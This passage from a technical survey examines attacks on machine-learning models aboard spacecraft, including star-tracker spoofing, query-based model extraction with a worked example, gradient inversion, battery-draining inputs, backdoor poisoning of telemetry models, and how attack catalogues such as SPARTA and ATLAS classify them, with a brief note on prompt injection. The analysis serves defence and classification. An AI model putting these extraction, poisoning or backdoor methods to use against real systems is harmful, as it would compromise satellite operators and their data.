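"Downlink spoofing" is a more exact label for this attack than "sensor spoofing". The attacker would imitate the satellite's transmitter, so the entry point is the radio link and the impact point is the ground segment. An onboard model would never receive the false images. "Sensor spoofing" is defensible because the users of the fire map do receive false measurements, but it is misleading because the satellite's sensor measured correctly. A better sensor would not prevent the attack, and neither would a more secure onboard computer unless the satellite also began to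 sign its data.

The experiment was also not designed to mislead a learned model, so it counts as a conventional attack. The same access would allow evasion if the attacker crafted the images to exploit a learned fire detector, or data poisoning if the attacker expected someone to train a model on them later.

### A forged star tracker

A star tracker photographs the sky, compares it with a catalogue of stars and reports the spacecraft's attitude. *Silent Subversion* (Vanlyssel, Roman and Anwar, 2026) showed how another component could impersonate it in NOS3, NASA's simulator for small satellites, which runs the agency's open-source core Flight System. Each message on the flight system's software bus carries a number that identifies the message's type, but the bus doesn't check which application sent it.

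The malicious component was disguised as an ordinary part from an outside supplier. It passed integration tests and stayed dormant for a set time. It then switched off the genuine star tracker and, once a second, sent false attitude data that appeared to come from that tracker. It also reported that the genuine tracker was still on.

COSMOS, the ground software, accepted the messages as star-tracker data. Its logs record commands from the ground and data from the satellite, but not messages between onboard applications. An investigator would therefore have found the operator's command to turn the tracker on, but not the internal command that turned it off.

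Vanlyssel and colleagues assume that the attacker is an insider at a supplier, or someone else who can alter a part before delivery. The attacker must also know the star tracker's message formats, timing and commands, and be able to invent attitudes that fit the satellite's motion. The flight software makes message formats easier to learn, because a supplier's program can obtain those of other applications when it is built. Lin, Henry and Dill describe how malicious radio commands could also affect the integrity of sensors on a satellite running the same flight software.

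COSMOS's acceptance of the messages shows only that their format was valid, because the software did not check whether the attitudes were physically plausible. An operator might still notice that the solar panels were producing too little power for the reported attitude. Vanlyssel and colleagues did not measure whether the false values turned the simulated spacecraft, nor did they test flight hardware or any learned model. The attack is sensor spoofing, because one component imitated another's measurements, but there is no evidence yet of how it would affect a learned fault detector.

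### One bad star tracker out of three

Spacecraft designers often guard against faulty sensors by including spares and setting limits on each sensor's readings. McAmis, Willison and colleagues (2026), in *The Compromised Satellite Peripheral Dilemma*, tested whether these measures also work against a malicious sensor. They connected the same NASA flight software to a simulation of a satellite in low orbit. The satellite had to turn to a new attitude using reaction wheels and either one star tracker or three. When there were three, a sensor fusion program combined their readings.

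A limit checker measured how much each tracker reading changed from one second to the next. Each reading is a quaternion, a set of four numbers between −1 and 1 that describes an attitude. The checker could switch off a tracker if the numbers changed too much or too little several times in a row.

The malicious tracker changed its numbers by an amount midway between the two limits, so it never raised an alarm. In a separate attack, it reported correct attitudes but held them back and sent them in bursts. McAmis and colleagues added up the angular error over the manoeuvre, in radians multiplied by seconds:

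| Situation | One tracker | Three trackers |
|---|---|---|
| All trackers honest, suitable limits | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| One tracker sends false attitudes | 161 to 230 | 74 to 157 |
| One tracker sends correct attitudes in bursts | 5.6 to 192 | 5.17 to 5.24 |

When trackers gave false attitudes, the satellite never reached its goal, even if only one of the three was compromised. The simulation stopped after 120 seconds, so a total error of 74 means an average error of at least 35 degrees. Fusion reduces the influence of a bad reading but does not necessarily remove it. If a program averaged three readings of one angle, a 90-degree error in one would shift the result by 30 degrees.

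Tighter limits would leave the attacker less room, but they can disable uncompromised sensors. When the checker was set to switch off a tracker after two successive changes of more than 0.01, the satellite failed the manoeuvre even without an attack, because an uncompromised tracker's readings change quickly during a turn. McAmis and colleagues identify a trade-off between strict limits, which risk losing the mission to a false alarm, and loose limits, which risk losing it to an attacker. The checker also has room for only 176 rules by default, and the star trackers alone used 51.

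This kind of limit does involve the trade-off, but the study does not show that every defence does. McAmis and colleagues concede that comparing the three trackers would have stopped their attack, because two would agree and the third would not. They object that this fails if an attacker controls two trackers, and that a subtle attacker might stay within the permitted difference. The second objection is weaker, because an attacker who must stay close to the correct readings can do only limited harm at any moment.

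The bursts are also less alarming than the false attitudes, since with three trackers they raised the error by no more than about 2%. The study reports that the manoeuvre took about 3.4% longer and suggests that such a delay could sometimes be catastrophic, but it includes no mission where that happened. Both attacks ran entirely in software, and the attitude controller was conventional.

### Authentication, attestation and comparison

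A false measurement can pass both authentication and attestation. Authentication verifies who sent a message. On a software bus, for example, each component could add a short code, calculated with its own secret key, that the bus checks before passing the message on. Attestation verifies what software a component is running, usually by having protected hardware report a fingerprint of that software.

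| Attack | Authentication | Attestation | Comparison with independent data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser on a sun sensor | No help | No help | Helps if the other sensor is unaffected |
| Component posing as a star tracker | Stops it if the keys are safe | May expose altered software | Helps |
| Malicious star tracker | No help, because its key is valid | May expose altered software | Helps while most trackers are honest |
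| False images on the downlink | Stops it if the satellite signs its data | No help | Helps if another station receives the real signal |

Authentication would have blocked the impostor in *Silent Subversion* but not the malicious tracker that McAmis and colleagues tested. Attestation can catch some malicious components by comparing a fingerprint of their software with a trusted one, but if the supplier's official software was malicious from the start, the fingerprints will match. Hallyburton and Pajic add that signatures usually cover a sensor's main program but not its calibration tables, which can also change its output. They write that attestation is not yet standard for sensors on ground vehicles. Vanlyssel and colleagues recommend both authentication and attestation for small satellites but did not build either, so the power and computing time these measures would use on such a satellite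 remain unmeasured.

Of the three, only comparison checks whether a reading is true. *Fuel as Identity* (2026) proposes a check of this kind for laser links between satellites. The receiving terminal steers towards the centre of all the light it sees, so a nearby spacecraft could pull it off target with a second beam. The proposed terminal would check that the light comes from within 50 microradians of the direction predicted by its star tracker and by signed orbit data. To capture the link, an attacker would have to shift the beam by about 140 microradians, which is outside that limit. The check fails if the star tracker itself is compromised.

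Comparison also helps only if the software acts on a disagreement. The vehicle that Hallyburton and Pajic attacked had working cameras but still drove into the obstacle, apparently because its software gave more weight to the compromised lidar.

When two sensors disagree, the spacecraft may not be able to tell which one is wrong, so a cautious spacecraft may stop work and enter safe mode. The Aerospace Corporation's *Spoofing* warns that attackers may try to provoke this response. A third independent sensor would let the spacecraft outvote a single bad one and keep working, but many small satellites have only one star tracker.

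## Model extraction, data leakage and resource exhaustion

Some attacks leave a model's answers correct. The attacker may want to steal the model or its training data, or to use up the time, power and storage that the model needs.

Three kinds of theft rely on querying a model, and they differ in what the attacker learns:

- Model extraction gives the attacker the model itself, either its parameters or a copy that gives the same answers.
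- Model inversion gives them features of the training data, such as the typical appearance of one class of object.
- Membership inference tells them whether a particular record was in the training data.

Model extraction and data leakage attacks both violate confidentiality, but extraction targets the model while data leakage attacks target the training data. An attacker might extract a copy of a ship detector to test camouflage against, or infer from the detector that the operator had a photograph of a particular harbour. Models trained on telemetry may contain more sensitive information. Weber and Franke (2024) point out in *Space-Domain AI Applications need Rigorous Security Risk Analysis* that records of past incidents can reveal a mission's weaknesses.

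### Solving for the weights

A logistic model estimates the probability *p* of one of two answers, for instance that a reading shows a fault. With two inputs, it has a bias *b* and two weights:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂

The left-hand side is called the log-odds, and anyone who sees the probability can calculate it. An attacker needs only three queries:

| Input | Probability returned | Log-odds | Result |
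|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 26.9% | −1 | *b* = −1 |
| (1, 0) | 73.1% | 1 | −1 + *w*₁ = 1, so *w*₁ = 2 |
| (0, 1) | 62.2% | 0.5 | −1 + *w*₂ = 0.5, so *w*₂ = 1.5 |

The attacker can now calculate the model's answer to any input. At (1, 1), for example, the log-odds are 2.5 and the probability is 92.4%. Rounding the probabilities to whole percentages would hardly help the defender, because the attacker would still estimate the parameters as −0.99, 1.99 and 1.48.

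A model with *d* inputs has *d* weights and a bias, so *d* + 1 queries are enough to recover them if the inputs are linearly independent. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, extracted a series of such models perfectly, with 41 queries on average and 113 at most. The number of queries does not depend on the amount of training data.

If the model returns only "fault" or "no fault", the attacker has to find the points where the answer changes. In the example, it changes at 0.5 along the first axis and at about 0.67 along the second. Halving the interval ten times locates each point to within a thousandth, so the search takes about 20 queries instead of three. It reveals only the ratios between the bias and the weights, which are enough to predict every label but not the probabilities. In the experiments by Tramèr and colleagues, this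 kind of search took about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many as when the model returned probabilities. Training a substitute model on well-chosen inputs took 827 queries, and the substitute matched the original on more than 99% of inputs. For neural networks and models with several classes, hiding the scores meant that the attacker needed up to 100 times as many queries.

Even with scores, copying a neural network takes more queries because its equations are not linear. For one small network with 2,225 parameters, 11,125 queries produced a copy that agreed with it on more than 99.9% of inputs. Tramèr and colleagues trained their victim models themselves, some of them on Amazon's and BigML's commercial services.

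Cryptographers have since developed ways to recover a network's weights almost exactly. A common type of neuron, the ReLU, outputs zero below a threshold and increases linearly above it. An attacker can look for the bends where neurons switch on and use them to work out the weights layer by layer. In 2025, a team led by Nicholas Carlini described a method that needs only the network's predicted labels and runs in time polynomial in the network's size. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) found an exception for neurons that are almost always on, because catching one as it switches gets exponentially harder with depth. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) then introduced a method that is several orders of magnitude faster.

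*End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, September 2026) presents the first complete extraction of trained deep networks from labels alone. The networks had four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons, and each copy agreed with its original on more than 98% of 100,000 random inputs. The attack assumes that the attacker knows the architecture and can submit any numbers as input, and that the model calculates with high precision. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) removes the need to know the architecture of convolutional networks, the usual kind for images. Its attack recovered the architecture of every network tested.

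The other two assumptions fit spacecraft poorly. Many onboard models run in a compressed, low-precision form, and an outsider can usually reach them only through a camera. The networks are also much larger. The telemetry forecaster in the Trojan Horse Hunt, for example, had millions of parameters. But an attacker may not need an exact copy, because a rough imitation can be enough to prepare an evasion attack and transfer it to the real model.

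Extracting a copy first also reduces the number of queries needed for inversion. Tramèr and colleagues extracted a face-recognition model with 41,216 queries, then used the copy on their own computer to reconstruct the faces of all 40 people in the training data. Inverting the original model would have taken about 800,000 queries.

Membership inference often relies on confidence scores too. Weber and Franke describe an attacker who varies an input until the score is perfect and concludes that the input matches a training record. A perfect score is weak evidence on its own, because models can give equally high scores to inputs that were not in their training data. A stronger test compares the score with those of similar models trained with and without the record.

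### Who can query a model in orbit

Few people are in a position to query a satellite's model:

| Person | What they can submit | What they see | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer who tasks the satellite | A place and a time | The images or detections they ordered | They cannot set the pixel values |
| Operator | Stored images, or prompts for a language model | Labels, and often raw scores | Few, but they may already have the model file |
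| Tenant of a shared payload | Whatever the model's interface accepts | Whatever the interface returns | Separation between tenants, and limits on computing time |
| Observer of the outputs | Nothing | Published or intercepted results | They cannot choose the inputs |

Weber and Franke expect most attempts to come from insiders who can use a model but have no access to the mission data. Thummala and colleagues mention a diagnostic or maintenance port as another way to gain access. Neither paper includes a test of extraction on a satellite.

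A tenant whose software runs beside the model might submit thousands of inputs in minutes. An attacker who has to send images by radio can submit far fewer; SpIRIT's uplink, for example, could not carry even one of the satellite's own full images in a day.

For small inputs such as telemetry readings, the timing of the queries matters more than their number. When a model returns scores, the attacker can choose all the inputs in advance, send them in one batch and collect the answers at a later pass. In a search based on labels, the attacker needs each answer before choosing the next input. With one exchange per pass and four passes a day, halving the search range ten times would take two and a half days, although many searches could run in parallel.

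Weber and Franke recommend hiding confidence scores, limiting query rates and giving access only to people who need it. Hiding the scores from everyone would have broken SpIRIT's retraining, because the team on the ground used them to choose which images to label. An operator could instead keep the scores in encrypted telemetry and give customers only the predicted labels.

None of these measures prevents someone from copying the model file from a ground server. This is model theft but not extraction, because the thief does not reconstruct the model from its answers. The copy is exact however large the network is, and it may be usable in white-box attacks on every satellite that runs the same version. Copying the file is a conventional intrusion with a confidentiality effect on the model, according to the test that separates attacks on machine learning from conventional ones. Encrypting the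 file and controlling access to the server would help protect against this theft, but would not stop a paying customer from reconstructing the model from its answers.

In a side-channel attack, the attacker infers a model's parameters from the processor's timing, power use or radio emissions, without needing the model file or the usual query interface. On a spacecraft, the attacker would generally need access to the hardware before launch or software on the same computer.

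### What shared updates reveal

Satellites that train a model together can keep their images on board and exchange only updates, but those updates contain information about the images. For a single neuron in the network's first layer, the gradient for each weight is its input multiplied by an error signal, and the gradient for the bias is the error signal alone. If two pixels have brightnesses of 0.2 and 0.8 and the error signal is 0.5, the satellite sends weight gradients of 0.1 and 0.4 and a bias gradient of 0.5. Anyone who reads these values can divide each weight gradient by the bias gradient to recover both pixels.

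Combining images makes this harder. If a second image has brightnesses of 0.6 and 0.4 and an error signal of −0.25, the summed gradients are −0.05, 0.3 and 0.25. Dividing the first two by the third, as before, gives −0.2 and 1.2, which match neither image.

For mixed updates and whole networks, attackers use gradient inversion. They start with an invented image, calculate the update it would have produced, and adjust the image until that update matches the one a participant sent. *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2021) found that a leading attack relied on two strong assumptions and, without them, worked only on low-resolution images. In *Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?* (2022), Hatamizadeh, Yin and colleagues found earlier attacks impractical when participants also update their batch-normalisation statistics, which keep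 values inside the network on a common scale. They then devised an attack that works in that setting.

*Uncovering Privacy Vulnerabilities through Analytical Gradient Inversion Attacks* (Eltaras, Malluhi and colleagues, 2025) describes a later attack that calculates training images directly from the gradients of convolutional layers. For some layers, it needs fewer than 5% of the equations that researchers had thought necessary. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) cites attacks on large batches and others that accumulate information over many rounds. These are general attacks on federated learning, and the results do not show how much a satellite's update would reveal. A satellite may train for many steps before it sends an update and then compress the result, which probably makes the training data harder to recover but does not guarantee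 its protection.

In split learning, the satellite runs only the first layers of a network and sends their outputs, called intermediate features, to a ground station, which runs the remaining layers and returns gradients. Lin and colleagues warn that the fewer layers the satellite runs, the closer its features are to the original image and the easier they are to invert. Leaving more of the work to the ground therefore saves the satellite power but exposes more of its data.

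Encryption between the satellite and the final recipient stops eavesdroppers and relay satellites from reading the data. The recipient can still read it, and may be a rented ground station whose operator follows the rules but studies the data received. If each link is encrypted separately instead, every relay can read the data too. A relay that combines updates to save bandwidth normally needs to read them under either scheme.

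Secure aggregation partly solves this problem. Each satellite adds random numbers to its update, and these cancel out when the server sums all the updates, so the server sees only the total. But if one satellite loses contact, its random numbers no longer cancel, and the others need a way to remove them. The server also can't compare individual updates to find malicious ones, as the median and Krum rules require.

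Differential privacy protects data even from the recipient by adding enough random noise to limit how much any single record can affect the result. The more noise a satellite adds, the less an attacker can learn about one image, but the less accurate the model becomes. Lin and colleagues note that radio errors and compression already degrade satellite updates, which leaves less room for further noise. Accidental errors can't replace the added noise because they aren't calibrated to meet a privacy limit.

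*GI-SMN* (2024) reports an inversion attack that overcame differential privacy, which adds noise to updates, and gradient pruning, which discards parts of them. It concludes that neither method is effective. That conclusion is too broad for differential privacy, because the protection depends on the amount of noise. Noise in the updates also does not keep the shared model secret, since every participating satellite receives a copy.

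### Longer processing and drained batteries

An attacker can slow a model down only if its workload depends on the input. A simple cloud filter does the same calculations for every image, so its running time barely varies. But many object detectors first propose boxes that might contain an object, then compare the boxes to remove overlapping duplicates. Comparing every pair takes 4,950 comparisons for 100 boxes and 499,500 for 1,000, so an image that produces ten times as many boxes can cause about 100 times as much work at this stage.

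Chen and colleagues measured such an attack in *Overload* (2024), which Shigol and colleagues cite. They altered images to confuse object detectors running on a small NVIDIA computer on the ground, and a single image could take about ten times as long as usual to process. Some satellites carry this kind of hardware, but the experiment did not test a satellite's power system or its response to a late result.

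For a rough estimate of what the same delay could do in orbit, suppose a detector receives one image a second, takes 0.1 seconds to process it, and draws 20 watts while working and 5 watts while idle. Its average draw is 6.5 watts, but if an attack makes each image take a full second, it draws 20 watts throughout. Over a 30-minute eclipse, its consumption rises from about 3 watt-hours to 10. Lin and colleagues put the battery capacity available for such work at 10 to 100 watt-hours, so the attack could empty the smallest batteries but would matter much less to the largest. They also cite a loss of up to 25% of battery capacity in about six months of charging and discharging in low orbit, and repeated deep discharges would add to the wear.

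An attacker could also lengthen processing by prompting a language model to give a very long answer. The model runs once for every token (a word or part of a word) it produces, which uses energy, and its stored context takes up more memory with each token.

The attacks proposed specifically for spacecraft remain untested. Weber and Franke suggest that hostile inputs could make an onboard model use too much computing power or bandwidth. Thummala and colleagues describe malware that increases the number of training passes enough to overload the computer or drain the battery. If the Moon-tracking CubeSat had run ten times as many passes as it did, training would have taken more than two hours, which is longer than one orbit. The attacker would need command access unless the satellite retrained automatically whenever its inputs changed and the attacker could cause that change from outside.

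Thummala and colleagues also suggest that an attacker could add unnecessary layers to a network and retrain it, so that the oversized model fills the satellite's storage. An intruder who can do this could fill the storage more easily with a meaningless file. The attack targets computing resources but doesn't depend on anything the model has learned, so it is better classed as conventional.

Limits on time, energy and output length would contain most of these attacks. Lin and colleagues discuss per-request energy budgets that shrink as an eclipse approaches. But a limit can also turn an attack on availability into one on integrity. If a ship detector can report at most 100 objects per image, an attacker could fill the list with false ships and push the real ones off it.

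## Published classifications compared

At least six published schemes could describe the attack that uses false ships to push real ones out of a detector's report. Their descriptions would differ because the schemes were built for different purposes.

Three of the six are public catalogues modelled on ATT&CK, a list of conventional attack methods kept by MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. The Aerospace Corporation publishes SPARTA (Space Attack Research and Tactic Analysis), the European Space Agency (ESA) publishes SPACE-SHIELD, and MITRE publishes ATLAS, which covers attacks on AI.

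| Scheme | What it groups attacks by | What it was built for |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's AI 100-2 | The attacker's goal, capability and knowledge | A common vocabulary for attacks on machine learning |
| Castanon Remy and Xu | Entry point and impact point | Locating attacks within a space system |
| Thummala and colleagues | Type of AI and six properties of the spacecraft | Helping spacecraft engineers assess threats to models |
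| SPARTA | The attacker's reason, then the method | Threats to spacecraft, with countermeasures |
| SPACE-SHIELD | The attacker's reason, then the method | Security monitoring and early mission design |
| ATLAS | The attacker's reason, then the method | Attacks on AI systems of any kind |

### Six properties of a spacecraft

Thummala and colleagues first divide models into predictive and generative (able to produce new text, images or data). They expect predictive models to face mainly evasion, and generative models mainly data poisoning. The evidence from space systems doesn't support this pairing. The poisoned forecasting models in ESA's Trojan Horse Hunt were predictive, and so was the navigation model that Thummala and colleagues say they poisoned. A hostile prompt could mislead a generative model like the one aboard YAM-9 without any change to its training data. The division also separates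 few cases, because the overwhelming majority of spacecraft models are predictive, as Thummala and colleagues note.

They then consider six parameters:

| Parameter | What differs between spacecraft | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mission context | What the model is for | A rocket that lands on a ship by camera is at more risk from altered deck markings than from someone inferring its training data |
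| Resource limits | Power, computing and downlink | A model built for speed may be easier to mislead, and a slow downlink delays the discovery of altered data |
| Learning method | Where and how the model trains | Attackers can reach a preloaded model through the ground, and a jointly trained one through another satellite |
| Storage | The type of memory | A solid-state drive can hold whole models, while the older EEPROM type holds small items such as thresholds |
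| Command access | How easily an intruder can send commands | Rented ground stations give more people a possible way in |
| Model exposure | Who can inspect or query the model | A maintenance port may accept queries |

A classification of attacks should be able to separate two different attacks on the same spacecraft. Two of the attacks on a servicing spacecraft are the misleading pattern painted on its client and the altered weights uploaded to the servicer. The servicer's mission, power budget, training method and storage are the same in both cases, so these four parameters can't be used to separate the attacks. Command access and model exposure come closer, because they correspond to what an attacker can do and know. But they describe how open the spacecraft is, which also doesn't change from one attack to the next.

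The parameters therefore describe conditions that make a spacecraft vulnerable. Thummala and colleagues wanted to help engineers work out which attacks a particular spacecraft is likely to face, and a profile of the spacecraft is the right starting point for that. They recommend looking for weaknesses under each parameter and then checking how these interact, for example whether a shortage of computing power rules out a defence for stored data. They also use the profile to anticipate new routes of attack. If spacecraft begin to fetch large models from data centres in orbit, an attacker could poison a model at a poorly secured data centre, and the spacecraft would then receive it over the crosslink.

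The profile is much less useful for comparing incidents. The same painted pattern would get a new description on every mission, so nobody could count how often such attacks occur.

### Poisoning as white-box, evasion as black-box

Thummala and colleagues do sort attacks in another part of the paper, where they arrange them in three groups:

- White-box: poisoning, backdoors and model inversion.
- Black-box: evasion, model extraction and membership inference.
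- Transfer: evasion again, and adversarial reprogramming, which uses chosen inputs to make a model perform a different task from the one it was built for.

Evasion appears in two of the three groups but also belongs in the white-box group, because gradient-based evasion is a white-box attack. Inversion doesn't have to be white-box, since an attacker can attempt it through queries. The transfer group describes how an attacker prepares, while the other two describe what the attacker knows about the target.

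Poisoning might look like a white-box attack because someone who breaks into the server where a team trains its model can often read the model as well as change the data. For a model trained before launch, the two kinds of access frequently come together, but only because the team keeps the files in the same place. An attacker who falsified the weather archive that SpIRIT's labels come from would corrupt the model's training without seeing any of its weights.

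Thummala and colleagues advise teams to keep the details of their models confidential to reduce the risk of white-box attacks. A team that mistakenly believed all poisoning to be white-box might expect this to prevent poisoning, but confidentiality does not protect against false labels.

### How SPARTA is organised

The Aerospace Corporation's *SPARTA User Guide* defines a tactic as the attacker's reason for an action, a technique as the way they carry it out, and a sub-technique as a more specific version of a technique. For example, reconnaissance is a tactic, gathering information about a spacecraft's design is one of its techniques, and gathering information about the spacecraft's software is a sub-technique. The other tactics are resource development, initial access, execution, persistence, defence evasion, lateral movement, exfiltration and impact. SPARTA includes attacks that are only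 theoretically possible, so an entry is not evidence that anyone has carried out the attack.

Three of its entries matter most for onboard models. Each entry's code gives the tactic (EX for execution, DE for defence evasion), the technique and the sub-technique.

The current version of The Aerospace Corporation's *Modify On-Board Values* (2022) covers, under EX-0012.13, poisoning that makes a model behave as the attacker wants. It lists false labels, biased sampling, clean-label backdoors and corrupted calibration data. The attacker may tamper with science archives, simulated scenes or telemetry, and the operator then uplinks the resulting model as a routine update. Later, a trigger in an image, a radio signal or telemetry can make the model misclassify something or suppress a detection.

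DE-0003.12 has the same name, Poison AI/ML Training Data, but here the poisoned model is a security feature. In The Aerospace Corporation's example, an attacker adds tainted data to an intrusion detector's training set so that the detector misses the attacker's activity.

The Aerospace Corporation's EX-0014.03 covers false sensor data of all kinds, including star-tracker readings, temperatures and payload measurements used in autonomy. It includes attacks that use light, magnetism, electrical signals or forged packets, so a laser aimed at a sun sensor and a component posing as a star tracker both fall under it. According to its description, which does not mention machine learning, a small, steady bias can lead a navigation filter to a wrong answer, while a sudden jump can trigger a fault response.

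### Why poisoning appears twice

SPARTA has two entries for poisoning because it groups methods by the attacker's goal. EX-0012.13 covers poisoning meant to change what the satellite does, such as training a cloud filter to discard pictures of a port. DE-0003.12 covers poisoning meant to keep the attacker hidden, such as training a CubeSat's intrusion detector to accept malicious messages. The tampering and the repair could be almost the same in both cases.

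This arrangement works less well when nobody knows the attacker's reason. In the earlier example, an attacker raised a temperature alarm's limit by adding false readings to its archive. If the attacker is overheating the part, the poisoning hides an attack in progress and DE-0003.12 fits, provided that a temperature alarm counts as a security feature. If the attacker is only waiting for the part to overheat by itself, there is no intrusion to hide and EX-0012.13 fits better. The archive would contain the same false readings either way, so an investigator could immediately record the target as training data but would have to guess the SPARTA code.

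SPARTA uses "evasion" differently from adversarial machine learning. In SPARTA, "defence evasion" means avoiding detection by any method, including changing a model through its training data, as in DE-0003.12.

EX-0012.13, the poisoning entry, is awkwardly placed for a different reason. Its parent technique is Modify On-Board Values, which The Aerospace Corporation defines as changing data that the spacecraft uses to make decisions, such as limit tables, timers and fault-handling rules. Training images on a contractor's server are not on board and may never be. Uploading altered weights fits the parent technique but not the poisoning entry, because it leaves the training data unchanged. An analyst who searched SPARTA for "AI/ML" might still file the altered weights under poisoning, and then look for bad data that doesn't exist.

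### Did SPARTA treat poisoning only as a way to hide?

Thummala and colleagues wrote in 2024 that SPARTA covered adversarial machine learning only as a way to weaken the detection of attackers. They cited DE-0003.12 and did not mention EX-0012.13.

That claim was wrong. EX-0012.13 dates from 19 October 2022 and was part of SPARTA's first version. The Aerospace Corporation's original text already described an attacker who gains "backdoor access to the machine learning model" by adding examples containing a trigger to the training data. The entry was still there in version 1.6, where The Aerospace Corporation's *Machine Learning Data Integrity* (2022) listed it among the techniques that this countermeasure addresses. Thummala and colleagues consulted one of their web sources five days before version 1.5.1 ended on 29 February 2024 (The Aerospace Corporation, *v1.5.1*, 2023), so they were probably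 using 1.5.1 or 1.6, both of which included the entry.

Their other criticisms are stronger. They consider the main threat to be an attacker who alters the physical object in front of the camera without tampering with the model, and neither poisoning entry covers this.

They also objected that SPARTA did not separate training on the ground from training in orbit, and the original EX-0012.13 did not. The current text, last changed in March 2026, describes attacks on ground training in some detail but doesn't discuss satellites that retrain their own models. On a satellite like SpIRIT, false labels sent by radio could take effect without anyone uploading a new model.

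Their third complaint was that the recommended countermeasures were generic, which is still largely true. The entry has grown from six countermeasures to eight, but only one, protecting training data, is specific to machine learning. Process whitelisting, for instance, allows only approved programs to run, but a backdoored model would run inside an approved program. According to the current description, whitelisting doesn't prevent the abuse of such programs. The advice on training data has improved. It now separates general damage from targeted errors and backdoors, and calls for operators to keep trusted versions of both the data and the model.

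### What the catalogues contain now

The current version of SPARTA, 4.0, extends it to ground systems. The Aerospace Corporation's *Ground Segment Cyber Defenses* divides these systems into six areas, including mission operations centres, ground stations and rented ground-station services. For each function, it identifies representative ATT&CK techniques and selects defences against them. This helps protect models, because most training happens on the ground. However, ATT&CK describes conventional intrusions, so the new guidance covers a break-in at a training server but not what the intruder then does to the data. An analyst still needs EX-0012.13 for that.

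ESA's *Space Attacks and Countermeasures Engineering Shield (SPACE-SHIELD)* focuses on the space segment and its communication links. It now lists 14 tactics and 62 techniques, counting a technique once for each tactic it appears under. Its stated purpose and scope do not mention AI. Weber and Franke found no AI-specific techniques in it in early 2024, and no addition of one has been confirmed since.

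Weber and Franke described a similar gap in ATT&CK. The gap exists partly because MITRE catalogues attacks on AI separately, in ATLAS. ESA modelled SPACE-SHIELD on ATT&CK alone, so SPACE-SHIELD would have started with the same gap.

ATLAS has entries for poisoning, evasion, extraction and most other attacks on models, and it is growing quickly. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) lists 15 tactics and 66 techniques for the September 2025 version. By November it had 16 tactics and 84 techniques, according to *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a guide from the security company Vectra AI. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that a joint project with companies contributed more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques. The project's latest phase ended in April 2026. ATLAS now has monthly releases, so any total soon goes out of date.

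Much of the recent growth in ATLAS concerns language models and AI agents. The project's first simulated attacks included prompt injection against company chatbots, in which hostile text overrides a model's instructions. This part of ATLAS has become relevant to satellites that take their tasks in plain English. An attacker would still have to get the text on board, either through the operator's uplink or perhaps as writing in a scene that the model interprets.

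ATLAS also gives each technique a maturity level. The lowest, "feasible", means that the technique has worked in research, and higher levels cover realistic demonstrations and real incidents. The level doesn't depend on which kind of system was attacked, so a method that criminals have used against a web service could have the highest level even if nobody has tried it on a satellite.

### Three attacks in every scheme

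Three cases show how far the schemes agree:

- **Backdoored telemetry model.** An attacker alters archived telemetry on a ground server, so that a forecasting model trained on it responds to a hidden trigger. The models that Kotowski and colleagues describe had backdoors of this kind.
- **Docking pattern.** Someone paints a pattern on a client satellite before launch, and it makes a servicing spacecraft's neural network misjudge the distance.
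- **Copied model.** A tenant on a shared payload reconstructs a ship detector from its answers.

The backdoor has worked with real ESA telemetry on ground computers. The other two remain hypothetical for spacecraft.

| Scheme | Backdoored telemetry model | Docking pattern | Copied model |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's AI 100-2 | One place: backdoor poisoning | One place: evasion | One place: model extraction |
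| Castanon Remy and Xu | One place: entry and impact in the ground segment | One place: entry and impact in the space segment | Unclear: entry at the payload, but no obvious impact point |
| Thummala and colleagues, six parameters | No place | No place | No place |
| Thummala and colleagues, attack types | Two places: poisoning and backdoors | Two places: black-box and transfer evasion | One place: model extraction |
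| SPARTA | Two places: EX-0012.13 or DE-0003.12, depending on the reason | No exact place: EX-0014.03 is the closest | Two general places: exfiltration, or reconnaissance of software design |
| SPACE-SHIELD | No AI-specific place in early 2024, and the ground is outside its main scope | No AI-specific place in early 2024 | No AI-specific place in early 2024, though exfiltration is one of its tactics |
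| ATLAS | Several places, one for each step | Several places, one for each step | Two places: stealing a model, or building a substitute for another attack |

ATLAS describes an attack as a series of steps, so a case can fit several entries, and the analyst should record all that apply. For the docking pattern, one entry covers obtaining physical items for an attack and another covers misleading the model. In the copy of ATLAS kept by MISP, an open-source project for sharing information about threats, the entry for physical items includes patterns printed on stickers, as well as laser pointers and lamps that disrupt sensors. The entry therefore covers equipment for both evasion and sensor spoofing.

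SPARTA's two poisoning entries are usually alternatives, and the analyst must choose between them according to the attacker's motive. ATLAS treats model copying in much the same way, because an attacker who wants the model itself and one who wants a copy to practise on may send the same queries. In the lists by Thummala and colleagues, backdoors appear in two places that overlap, since poisoning is one way to plant a backdoor. Anyone who counted incidents by adding up codes could therefore count one attack two or three times.

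The copied model is hard to place in Castanon Remy and Xu's classification because the detector keeps working normally. The harm may appear only later, when someone uses the copy to design camouflage for a ship. How the attacker made the copy also affects how the attack is classified. Stealing the model file from a ground server is not extraction, but it would still fit in ATLAS as ordinary data theft.

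An analyst can avoid most of these difficulties by writing down the target, access and effect before looking up any codes, because those three do not depend on which catalogue the operator uses.

The docking pattern fits EX-0014.03 only if the camera and the neural network together count as a distance sensor. In that case, a reading of 12 metres instead of 10 is a false measurement. The camera's own reading is true, because the pattern really is on the client.

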